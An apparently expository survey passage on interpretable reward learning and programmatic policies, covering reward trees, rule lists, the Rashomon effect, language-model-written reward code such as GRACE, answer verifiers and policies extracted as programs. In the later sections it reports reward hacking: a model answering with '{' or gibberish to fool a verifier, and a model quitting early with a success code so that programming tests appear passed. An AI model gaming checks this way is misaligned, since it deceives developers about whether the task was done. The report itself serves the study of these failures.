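| Land | Fifteen terms, four of them sudden limits | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The negative figure means the agent did slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a learned reward sometimes gives more helpful guidance along the way.

The trees had about 20 leaves, and the better kind fell short of good flying by 4 to 12 per cent of the gap between good and random flying. Performance did not drop much when the program gave the wrong answer in up to about 20 per cent of comparisons, or when the learner had only a quarter of the data.

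The trees did worst on Follow, which has the simplest true reward. The formula "distance, plus 0.05 times closing speed, plus 10 times tilt error" is easy to read, but a tree can only approximate a slope with a series of steps. With $N$ equal steps it misses by up to $1/(2N)$ of the full range, so even ten leaves on one feature leave an error of up to 5 per cent. Dividing three features into $k$ levels each requires $k^3$ leaves, so 20 leaves are too few for even three levels of each. The reward is also constant within a leaf, so an agent there gains nothing by getting closer to its target. However, a tree can represent an altitude limit with a single split, which no weighted sum of altitude and other features can do. The gap between trees and networks narrowed as the true reward became less linear, although Bewley and colleagues say that three tasks are too few to establish the trend.

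A designer who expects people's objectives to be simple still has to ask which form can express them simply. Trees whose leaves hold small weighted sums instead of single numbers would suit Follow better, but each leaf would contain more to read.

### What reading the tree revealed

The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves. It learned the altitude limit of 50 exactly and gave a low reward below it, and agents that used the tree broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. It did not learn the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft. Its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so, all else being equal, it rewards being 1 unit away as highly as being 20 away. It also split on features that the true reward never used, such as closing speed. These splits may have done no harm, since the tree's regret was slightly negative.

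One leaf gave a high reward for being more than 73 units away, which makes little sense in a chase. The researchers traced it to a single step of the flight ranked eighth best of the 200. The learner had given that step a share of the credit for the flight's rank. The researchers also traced the low reward below the altitude limit to 30 steps in four flights. In all 49 comparisons between a flight that visited this low-reward leaf and one that visited the neighbouring leaf instead, the program had chosen the second flight.

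Bewley and colleagues knew the true reward when they read the tree. An auditor who does not know it would see that being closer than 43.3 is good, but she would have to think of asking whether an aircraft can get too close. She would also learn little from seeing that the tree ignores a feature, because a tree with 17 leaves has 16 splits and so ignores at least 14 of the 30 features. The experiments on capture-the-flag specifications also give little reason to expect a tree layout alone to help her, because it did not significantly improve accuracy. She can still count the steps that support each leaf and distrust a leaf supported by only one, because this tracing does not require knowing the true reward.

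Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, explain that pilots recognise good handling when they see it but cannot always explain it, so such a tree could make their judgment explicit for trainees. The paper reports the same tasks and regret figures, so it is not a second test, and it leaves trials with real pilots to future work. It also proposes learning a separate tree for each expert and comparing them to find where the experts disagree.

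### Trees that look at images

All these questions concern features that someone has defined. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) try to do without such features by replacing each yes-or-no question with a probability. In the simplest version, a step with inputs $x$ goes left with probability $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where the learner chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A slight change to a weight slightly changes the reward, so the learner can train the whole tree at once, like a neural network, and the inputs can be the pixels of an image.

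The trained tree can compute its reward in two ways. Suppose a step has a 70 per cent chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 30 per cent chance of reaching a leaf worth 0. The soft reward is the probability-weighted average, 0.7. The hard reward is the value of the most likely leaf, 1, which a reader can trace to one path through the tree.

One test used a cart that has to balance a pole while staying on a short track. The true reward was 1 for each step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. Kalra and Brown used comparisons between random runs to train a tree with three questions. They inspected the tree and found that it depended almost entirely on the pole's angle and contained no clear rule about the track. In the random runs, the pole had nearly always fallen long before the cart reached the end of the track.

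| Average score out of 200 | Hard tree | Neural network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart starts near the centre | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| Cart starts at the edge of the allowed track | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

When the agent starts in the usual position, its behaviour makes the tree look perfect. The network had the same flaw, but Kalra and Brown had to train an agent on it to find out. They could see the tree's flaw before training an agent, partly because the tree had only two inputs and barely used one of them. More varied data might not have repaired this tree, because the true reward has four limits and three straight cuts cannot mark them all exactly. But the network had no such restriction and failed anyway, so the data alone were enough to cause the problem.

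The trees were harder to read when the inputs were images. In one test, an agent moved around a grid in which each square showed a handwritten digit, and the reward was the digit's value. For the digits 0 to 3, a tree with three questions was enough, and maps of the important pixels showed that one question tested for the upright stroke of a 1 and another for the middle of a 3. With hard rewards, the agent earned 95 per cent of the best possible return, compared with 99.5 per cent for a network. For all ten digits, the tree had 15 questions and earned 93 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the network, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how it sorted the digits. This tree had 16 leaves, about as many as the aircraft trees, but it was harder to read because each question used a weighted sum of 784 pixels instead of a familiar quantity such as altitude.

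For two Atari games, they sorted game frames by how likely a question in the tree was to send them left, and looked at the frames at each end. In Breakout, where players earn points by hitting bricks, the tree rewarded screens with bricks missing. In Beam Rider, it gave a high reward when a shot was about to hit an enemy ship and none once it had hit. The screen flashes yellow both when a ship explodes and when the player loses a life, and the learner had apparently confused the two. Agents trained on this reward hid at one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a network's reward did the same, but again the problem had been visible in advance only in the tree.

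The trees also performed worse than the network in these games. The best tree's average score over the middle half of the results was 29 in Breakout and 95 in Beam Rider, compared with 49 and 255 for the network. Both tree scores came from soft rewards, which mix all the leaves and so lose the single decision path that made the tree readable.

### Rule lists and the claim that readability is free

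A rule list is a tree with only one branch. As a reward for the laundry robot, it might give −5 if the robot is in the nursery, otherwise 10 if the robot is putting laundry into the washing machine, and otherwise −0.1. Each rule applies only when none of the earlier ones do.

The best-known results for rule lists concern prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a list that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors. Anyone can see that the list uses age and sex, whether or not they approve.

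The program that found the list, CORELS, looks for the smallest value of

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, each rule must correct at least 1 per cent of the cases to be included. Pruning a reward tree makes a similar trade between accuracy and size. But a reward tree grows by adding whichever question looks best at each step, while CORELS proves that no other list does better. CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data.

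Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models mattered more, because it led the team to correct the data and drop false assumptions.

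### Many equally good models

There is also a theoretical argument that a readable model should usually be available. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every candidate whose error on the data is within a small margin $\theta$ of the best:

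$$\{\, f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

Here $F$ is the hypothesis class, $\hat{L}$ is the error on the data and $\hat{f}$ is the candidate with the smallest error. If this set is large, it probably contains a simple candidate.

To see why, suppose one candidate in a hundred is good. A random selection of 460 then has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one good candidate. Nobody chooses a readable class at random, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial. But simple models are often spread fairly evenly among complicated ones. For example, a step function with enough steps can closely follow any smooth curve.

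Their more realistic argument needs two conditions. Every good complicated model must have a simple one within some distance $\delta$, and moving that distance must change the error by no more than $K\delta$ for some constant $K$. Then if a complicated model's error is at least $K\delta$ below the cut-off, the nearby simple model also meets the cut-off. A large Rashomon set can contain more complicated models with that margin.

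They also looked at 52 public datasets and steadily enlarged the model class, using deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials. In all 52, the error of the best model fell at first and then levelled off, while the share of candidates that were good began to shrink. As a quick test, they suggest that practitioners first run several standard methods. If very different methods do about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a readable model is likely to succeed.

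Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates and narrows the argument. Breiman believed that accurate models must be complicated, but Rudin replies that Breiman was comparing them with straight lines and with trees grown one question at a time, the best simple models that computers could then produce. Software can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, and can even list all the good ones for a dataset. Rudin attributes the Rashomon effect to noise. If the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, complicated models lose their advantage on new cases and many simpler ones do about equally well. Very small models match complicated ones on most noisy tables of data, but neural networks dominate tasks with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, and Rudin says the effect may be weaker there.

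Preference data fall somewhere in between. People's comparisons are noisy, but the clips they compare may be images, which lack the relevant features until someone defines them or a network learns them. The argument seems to hold for prediction with the 30 aircraft features, since the trees predicted the program's choices better than the networks did on Follow and Land.

### When a system optimises the model

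Even so, the trees had higher regret than the networks on both of those tasks, so matching a network's accuracy on comparisons did not produce equally good flying.

Semenova and colleagues assume that new cases come from the same source as the data. This is roughly true for a model that predicts arrests, as long as the population stays the same. But a system that optimises a reward looks for situations where the reward is high, and some of these may be rare or absent in the data. Rewards in the Rashomon set need only fit the data about equally well overall, so they can differ in those situations. A larger set is more likely to include a readable reward, but it also leaves more room for such differences.

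The odd leaf in the Chase tree covers one of the 4,000 steps in the data, so its error barely affects the tree's average accuracy. An error that rare is usually tolerable in a predictor. But if an agent trained on the tree's reward found a way to stay in that leaf for a whole flight, it would collect the mistaken reward at all 20 steps, so the error may determine what the agent does.

Networks face the same difficulty. A network is also one member of the set, and training picks it for reasons unrelated to what the person wants. The pole-balancing network failed at the edge of the track, as the tree did. This is a fair defense of readable rewards against anyone who thinks networks are safe, but it shows only that readability does no additional harm in such cases. The further claim that a readable reward is better because people can catch the mistake holds only if someone inspects the reward.

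The defender can also point out that if software can list all the small trees that fit, the designer can look for situations in which they disagree and ask the person about those. Roy and Huang's learner chooses its questions about formulas this way, and in the carpet example the method would lead straight to house 2. It works better with trees than with networks because a list of small trees can be complete, whereas two networks may disagree only in situations nobody thought to check.

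New data also help if they come from the optimiser. The aircraft learner compared flights by an agent that was already optimising the current tree, so errors in the tree that the agent exploited tended to show up in the next comparisons. The pole-balancing tree lacked this protection because it was learned only from random runs. The protection lasts only while the comparisons continue. After that, a new environment or a stronger optimiser can lead the agent to states that the comparisons never covered.

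Reward trees of Bewley's kind also cap the reward an agent can earn per step. Each leaf's value is an average of per-step returns from the data, so no situation, however strange, can earn more per step than the best trajectory averaged. A weighted sum has no such cap, because a feature can grow far beyond its range in the data and raise the reward with it. The cap limits the size of each mistaken reward, but an agent can still collect that reward repeatedly.

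Better search might close some of the remaining gap. Bewley and colleagues grew their trees one question at a time, which is the weakness Rudin finds in older decision trees, and they say this method should be improved. The 12 per cent regret on Follow therefore reflects the limits of both small trees and the search, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

None of these answers helps if the vocabulary lacks a feature that matters. The aircraft experiments could not test this, because the 30 features available to the trees included every feature in the three true rewards.

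## Rewards written as code

A reward tree can only test features that someone has defined, but a program can compute new ones. Given a floor plan and the household robot's position, a few lines of Python can determine which room the robot is in. A program can also track what has happened so far, as a reward machine does. A general-purpose language such as Python can express any reward a computer can calculate, including every reward machine and reward tree.

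Code can express any neural network, because a network is a long series of simple calculations that someone could write out line by line. Requiring code therefore does not make an objective readable. The limits on the set of possible objectives come from the program's allowed length, the learner's search method, and the other functions the program may call.

A length limit alone still allows an enormous number of programs. With 100 possible characters, there are $10^{2000}$ texts of 1,000 characters, or about 25 lines of code. By the bound Wilson states, a learner that weighted them all equally would need about 230,000 examples to guarantee an error on new cases within 10 percentage points of its error on the examples. Recent systems can work from a handful of demonstrations because a language model proposes the candidate programs, and it mostly writes code that resembles its training data.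 The model may therefore never propose a program for an unusual objective, even if that program is short enough to meet the limit.

### Who defines success

In early work, people wrote most of the reward code. In Zhou and Li's programmatic reward design (2022), an engineer writes the structure of the program, such as its subgoals, and the method infers the missing numbers from demonstrations.

Eureka, a 2023 system, has a language model write the whole program. As Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) explain in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Eureka gives the model the environment's source code, asks for a batch of reward functions and trains an agent on each. The model then receives a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and revises the most promising candidates. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's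 rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks.

A person still has to give Eureka a measure of success for choosing among the reward functions it generates. The generated reward mainly helps the agent learn, much like the temporary penalties that Knox and his colleagues suggest for self-driving cars.

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use demonstrations instead of a measure of success. Their system works as follows:

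1. A language model reads some of the demonstrations, along with trajectories from an agent that acts at random. It writes a set of Python functions that take a state and return a number.
2. The system scores each function by how well it separates the expert's states from the others.
3. It picks functions to revise, favouring those with high scores. The language model sees the code, some states that the function scored wrongly and the numbers it gave them, and writes a corrected version.
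4. The system keeps the 20 best functions and repeats the scoring and revision for up to 100 generations.
5. If necessary, it trains an agent on the best function, adds the agent's trajectories to the negative examples and resumes the search.

The score of a reward function $r$ is

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\ln D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\ln(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

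where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. $D_r(s)$ acts as an estimate of the probability that the state came from the expert. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is 0.5, a reward of 2 gives an estimate of 94 per cent and a reward of −3 gives 9 per cent. The score is therefore highest when the expert's states get high rewards and all others get low ones.

In one task, an agent had to go to an object such as a red ball. An early program gave it the full 100 points for being within one square of the ball. The revised program gave those points only if the agent was also facing the ball.

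### How well the programs worked

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on four simulated walking robots, on the clock app of an Android phone, and on 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. Eight demonstrations per BabyAI level were enough for GRACE to find programs that gave all the expert's states higher rewards than the negative states, including in trajectories the search had not used. On the phone, 8 to 12 demonstrations per task gave the same result.

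They then trained agents on the programs. For comparison, they trained others on the true reward and on GAIL, a standard method in which a neural network learns to tell the expert from the agent and its output serves as the reward. These are some of the success rates in BabyAI:

| Level | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors in order | 100% | 100% | 37% |
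| Go to a door | 74% | 99% | 37% |
| Open a door in a given place | 39% | 100% | 40% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Put an object between two others (new) | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Sort balls into rooms by colour (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents trained on GRACE's programs sometimes outperform agents trained on the true reward, probably because the true reward gives an agent nothing until it succeeds, while the programs give credit for getting closer. On the walking robots, with GPT-4o as the language model, agents trained on the programs earned 77 to 97 per cent as much as agents trained on the true reward. GAIL, when given 200 demonstrations, did better than GRACE on the humanoid, the most complicated robot.

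Sapora and colleagues designed the three new levels themselves, so the language model could not have seen them in its training data. They are therefore the best test of whether GRACE can recover an unfamiliar objective. Two were too hard for agents even with the true reward. On the third, agents using a program that perfectly separated the expert's states from the negative ones succeeded less than half as often as agents using the true reward.

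Some of the programs also left out part of the task. For the two doors, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order. For the coloured balls, it sometimes returned one that required the agent to pick up and drop both balls but ignored where they landed. Sapora and colleagues say a suitable negative example easily fixes such errors, and that the agent's own attempts can supply one. Without such an example, someone has to notice what is missing, as with the nursery.

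### What the programs contain

*GRACE* describes code as inherently interpretable. *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves reward code for robot navigation, likewise argues that code promotes interpretability by defining each component explicitly. But *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) describes Eureka's rewards as lacking interpretability, although they are also code. Two programs that GRACE produced give some support to both views.

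The reward for setting a timer on the phone takes about 220 lines of code. Most of them extract the requested time from the instruction and the current digits from a description of the screen. The scoring is simple, with 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for typing correct digits, and 100 for getting all of them right.

A patient reader can find several problems in the program. It gives the 100 points before the timer starts, which is fine if the task is only to enter the digits, but not if the user needs the timer to run. The code includes a function that checks whether a timer is running, but the reward calculation never uses it. The program also misreads some requests because it looks for digits followed by "hour", "minute" or "second". It finds no digits in "half an hour", so it sets the goal to 60 seconds, and it reads "1.5 hours" as "5 hours".

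GRACE's reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is only 36 lines long, but it refers to numbered quantities such as `state[0]` without explaining what they are. One comment describes a strong bonus for negative values of `state[0]`, which are typical of the expert, but the code adds a negative number to the reward. Across all the relevant lines, a value of −1 loses 2.5 points and a value of 1 loses 2, so the code penalises the expert's typical values slightly more than the corresponding positive ones. Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards still earned at least 95 per cent of what the true reward produced, so watching them would probably not have exposed the discrepancy.

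Even a short program can be hard to understand if its meaning depends on the functions it calls. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that abstractions in code can reveal the broader picture but obscure important details. GRACE gradually builds a library of functions that its programs share, so a mistake in one function can affect many rewards. If those functions are readable, an auditor can trace the calls to the mistake.

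She can't do this if a call leads to a neural network. Sapora and colleagues say that code handles images poorly, and suggest letting programs call object detectors. A reward for finding the cat could then be the single line `return detects_cat(image)`. Anyone can read that line, but they can learn almost nothing from it about which images the agent will be rewarded for, such as whether a photograph of a cat would be enough.

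Memery and Subr write their detectors as code, for events such as a ball rolling over an obstacle, and their reward programs call these detectors by name. The search penalises long detectors, but its score depends on whether similar simulations produce similar annotations and whether the detector adds anything new, not directly on whether a detector labelled "bounce" detects bounces. In the final library, each label stands for a weighted combination of several detectors, so a reader has several definitions to check. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the reward code together with the observations an agent receives, which gives an auditor another program to check.

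### Whether people find the mistakes

Sapora and colleagues did not test whether people could find mistakes in GRACE's programs. The closest experiments use shorter code or simpler rewards.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) reports a study of 86 Python programmers. Each saw short functions, written descriptions of them, and assertions that a language model had written to check the functions' output. The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, about as many as by guessing. They were equally confident about both. One incorrect assertion failed if a shared item appeared twice in the first of two lists, and only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw it rejected it.

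Comments explaining the assertions did not help overall. Programmers were more confident with comments that left out a condition than with no comments, and less accurate than with complete comments. More experienced programmers did no better, and the complexity of the assertions did not explain the errors. Auditing a reward program is harder in one respect. These programmers could compare each assertion with a correct function and a description, but an auditor may have only her own idea of what she wants.

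Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The participants saw 12 ranked trajectories of an agent that had to find food and water, then chose between pairs of simple reward functions. When they had only the reward functions and the trajectories, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw a score for how well each reward function agreed with the ranking. Without ties, the score is

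$$\frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

so a reward function that agrees on five pairs out of six scores 0.67.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights in a reward for landing a spacecraft. All 11 could see the total reward for each of 30 clips, which were arranged in pairs and labelled with an expert's preferences. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the practitioner had also seen the agreement score, and 20 per cent otherwise. These figures are rough, with only five or six people in each group, but they fit the earlier evidence that people judge an objective better by its effect on particular cases than by reading it. Someone still has to supply the cases, and the researchers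 assumed that the eight features could express what the expert wanted.

Some newer systems have a neural network judge the cases instead. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) has a model write ten reward programs, then trains agents on each. A model that can interpret images compares the agents' behaviour in pairs, in a chess-style tournament, and the results help determine which programs to keep, revise or drop. The system is given no demonstrations or success rates and, in its hardest tests, no description of the task. *RDA* (2026) starts from a written instruction, but it too revises its reward code based on a visual analysis of the agents' behaviour.

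People can read the code of the final reward in these systems, but they cannot inspect why a neural judge selected it. That choice matters a lot because good candidates may be rare. Cardenoso and Caarls, whose system uses language models to devise the measure of success, find that the average generated reward fails and that developers need several runs to find a good one.

### Code and neural judges in mathematics

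Mathematics allows a more direct comparison of code with a neural judge. Developers often train language models on problems with known answers and reward the model when its answer matches. A rule-based verifier checks for a match with hand-written code. A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether the two answers are equivalent.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based verifiers on problems from four datasets. The answers these verifiers accepted were almost always correct, but they also rejected correct answers, such as 45° when the known answer was π/4. Huang and colleagues report that rules rejected 14 per cent of correct answers, which matches the average for the simplest verifier, which mostly compares text. The two that can parse mathematical notation rejected 7 to 8 per cent. On general science questions, all three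 rejected more than 40 per cent of correct answers.

Huang and colleagues then trained a language model using one of the rule-based verifiers. In another run, they added a small model-based verifier to recheck the answers that the rules had rejected, and the average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. They trained the small verifier further on labelled examples, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But when they used it as part of the reward, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, and the share of correct answers later fell steeply. The language model had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

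A simple calculation shows why wrongly accepting answers is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting them. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the verifier rejects a share $a$ of correct answers. Trying to solve the problem then earns $p(1-a)$ on average. If the verifier accepts a nonsense answer with probability $b$, nonsense earns more whenever

$$b > p(1-a)$$

In a separate test, the further-trained verifier accepted answers of the "{" type 29.5 per cent of the time. A model that can solve a hard problem only a quarter of the time therefore earns more reward from such an answer than from trying to solve the problem. With rules, $b$ is close to zero, so solving more problems still earns more reward even if the rules reject 14 per cent of correct answers. However, the rejections slow learning and favour answers in a format that the rules recognise.

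In its 2025 report on R1, a language model trained to reason, DeepSeek gave a similar reason for using rule-based rewards. It avoided neural reward models because they may be vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process.

However, some neural verifiers also resist exploitation. One, xVerify, gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Its larger version accepted about 1 per cent or less of the main kinds of nonsense, and Huang and colleagues found no reward hacking when they trained with it. Being readable therefore does not by itself make rules safer. But a developer who reads them can more easily see why the code rejected 45° and add a rule for converting degrees. Adding rules becomes impractical when correct answers can take many forms, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026)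 finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

If a language model doesn't exploit a verifier in one training run, that is only weak evidence that the verifier is safe. Before it was trained further, the small verifier accepted answers like "{" 24 per cent of the time, but the language model never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect the model was not capable enough.

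### Passing the tests without doing the task

Rules are also easier to exploit when they have to check whether a program works, because the model then writes code that runs alongside the tests. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a model in training learned to pass programming tests without writing the required code. One method was to make the program quit before all the tests had run, with the exit code that normally indicates success. The tests were readable, but the flaw was in the surrounding code, which treated that exit code as proof that they had passed.

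GRACE's timer reward has a similar weakness. It searches the description of the whole screen for phrases such as "5 minutes 0 seconds", whether or not the timer is open. If the task is to set a five-minute timer, an agent could collect the 100 points by typing that phrase into an alarm's label.

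## Policies written as programs

A reward program does not determine exactly how an agent trained on it will behave. A programmatic policy specifies the agent's action in every situation, so an auditor can read what the agent will do, but not what it is meant to achieve.

### Reading behaviour instead of aims

Suppose the household robot runs this program:

```
if person_distance < 1:
    move_forward(speed=0.2)
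elif room_ahead == 3:
    turn_left()
else:
    move_forward(speed=0.5 + 0.1 * battery)
```

The battery level lies between 0 and 1, so the robot never drives faster than 0.6 metres per second in any house. An auditor can also check whether the robot ever drives into room 3. It does if someone is standing within a metre of it, because it then follows the first rule and skips the second. Swapping the two rules fixes this.

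No optimiser comes between this program and the robot's behaviour, so the robot can't exploit a loophole in it as it might with a reward. But the program doesn't record why the robot should avoid room 3. If room 3 is the nursery, and the family moves to a house where the nursery is room 5, the robot will enter it. A penalty for entering nurseries would still work in the new house if the robot could recognise the nursery. If a leak leaves room 3 as the only way to the washing machine, the robot will keep turning left, and the program doesn't show whether its owner would rather it entered the room to do the laundry.

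A policy written as a program still depends on an objective. A person or software chose that program over others, usually because it earned a high reward or resembled good behaviour. A mistake in the reward can lead to a bad program, and the auditor then has to recognise the mistake from its effects on the program's rules.

### A small language for racing cars

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, learned programs that steer and accelerate a simulated racing car using 29 sensors. Their language allows arithmetic on current and past sensor readings. A designer narrows it with a sketch, a grammar that fixes the program's general shape. Their sketch allowed only programs that switch between PID controllers, the kind of controller that many machines use to hold a quantity near a target. One program for the accelerator computes

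$$3.97\,(g - r_t) + 0.01 \sum_{i=0}^{4} (g - r_{t-i}) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the engine speed at step $t$ and $g$ is its target. The target is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. If the engine speed holds steady at 0.42, the output is about 0.08 at the centre and −0.08 anywhere else. A reader can also see that the program ignores 27 of the 29 sensors.

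Searching the language directly works badly, so the method uses a neural network as a guide:

1. Train a network to drive by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Let it drive the track, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
3. Try programs similar to the current one, tune their numbers, and keep the one whose actions are closest to the network's.
4. Let that program drive, add the situations it gets into to the record along with the actions the network would have taken there, and repeat until the reward stops improving.

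The last step is needed because a program that strays from the network's path soon reaches situations the network never visited. When either this step or the sketch was removed, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap.

The finished program took 62 seconds per lap on an easy track, compared with 54 for the network, and 159 seconds on a harder one, compared with 110. Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings, the program's accelerator output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved that the output always stays between −54.53 and 53.03, but concede that this is not very useful here because the simulator cuts off extreme values. They did not test whether people understood the programs because, they say, experiments cannot easily demonstrate interpretability.

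### Turning a network into a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) represents policies as decision trees, with an action in each leaf instead of a reward. Its method, VIPER, also copies a trained network and collects new situations by letting the copy act, but it gives some disagreements between the copy and the network more weight than others.

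To see why, imagine a corridor with a prize of 30 down a turning on the left and a prize of 29.5 at the far right. The expert goes left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left makes the same choice as the expert at every point but one, misses the turning and gets nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the expert almost everywhere and gets 29.5. VIPER therefore gives each state $s$ a weight

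$$V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return the network expects from $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return if it first takes action $a$. A state counts for more if the worst action there would be costly, such as when a balancing pole is about to fall.

With these weights, a tree of 769 nodes played the video game Pong perfectly, matching the network. Plain imitation needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. Balancing a pole took only three nodes. For a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

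The most instructive proof concerns a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The network and a tree with 31 nodes both scored perfectly over 50 games. Bastani and colleagues then used a solver to check whether the ball, starting in the upper half of the screen, always returns there within 40 steps, which would mean the player never loses. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge and the paddle wavers, so it may miss. They fixed the tree by adding one rule at the top and proved that the new version never loses. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked. The network did not make this mistake, but they had no way of knowing whether it made others.

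Such a proof needs an exact model of the game. Bastani and colleagues had none for the original Pong, so they proved only that small changes in the input would not change the tree's action at five chosen points. Their proof that the pole stays up covers ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

A tree that a solver can check may still be far too large to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER. The rules behind an action can always be traced, but people cannot work through a deep tree. Some of the size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not make the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

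### What the translation changes

For a programmatic policy, the hypothesis class is the set of programs the language allows. Class misspecification means that the best policy for the true objective is not in that set. The best available program may then act worse than a network, and a program that imitates the network must differ from it in some states. How much this matters depends on which states those are, as the corridor example shows.

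One response is to keep the network close to what a program can copy. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduces PROPEL, a method that starts from a simple program, trains a network to make small corrections to it, and searches for a new program that imitates the two combined. It then repeats the process from the new program. PROPEL works with either the PID language or trees. The table gives median lap times over 25 runs, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets.

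| Policy | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 79 s (24%) | 101 s (40%) | most crashed (92%) |
| Program copied from the network, 2018 method | 108 s (24%) | 163 s (40%) | most crashed (92%) |
| Tree copied from the network by VIPER | 84 s (24%) | 111 s (40%) | most crashed (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 94 s (4%) | 147 s (12%) | 257 s (16%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78 s (4%) | 110 s (16%) | 236 s (36%) |

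The copies crashed exactly as often as the networks they copied. PROPEL crashed much less often, but it had the advantage of starting from a hand-written controller that was very slow and never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it failed on several tracks.

They also prove a bound on PROPEL's average regret over $T$ rounds. Under some simplifying assumptions it is of order

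$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how inexactly the program copies its target, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are the noise and bias in the network's training signal. Copying errors therefore do not pile up from round to round. But this is regret compared with the best program in the language. If every program in the language drives badly, the bound still holds.

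Newer methods can train programs without a network to copy. They give every program up to a certain size a probability, let the mixture act, and adjust the probabilities and the numbers inside the programs by the same small steps that train networks. At the end, someone has to pick one program. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, show how badly this can go. In one task, an ant-like robot crosses a maze. The mixture scored 363, the most probable program scored −506, and further training brought it back only to −224. They derive the change in return from the choice as

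$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[m\,(Q_{\text{keep}} - Q_{\text{del}})\big]$$

where $m$ is the total probability of the discarded parts, and $Q_{\text{keep}}$ and $Q_{\text{del}}$ are the average values of acting on the parts kept and discarded. With $\gamma = 0.99$, discarding 30 per cent of the probability costs 3 points of return if the discarded parts were worth 0.1 more on average.

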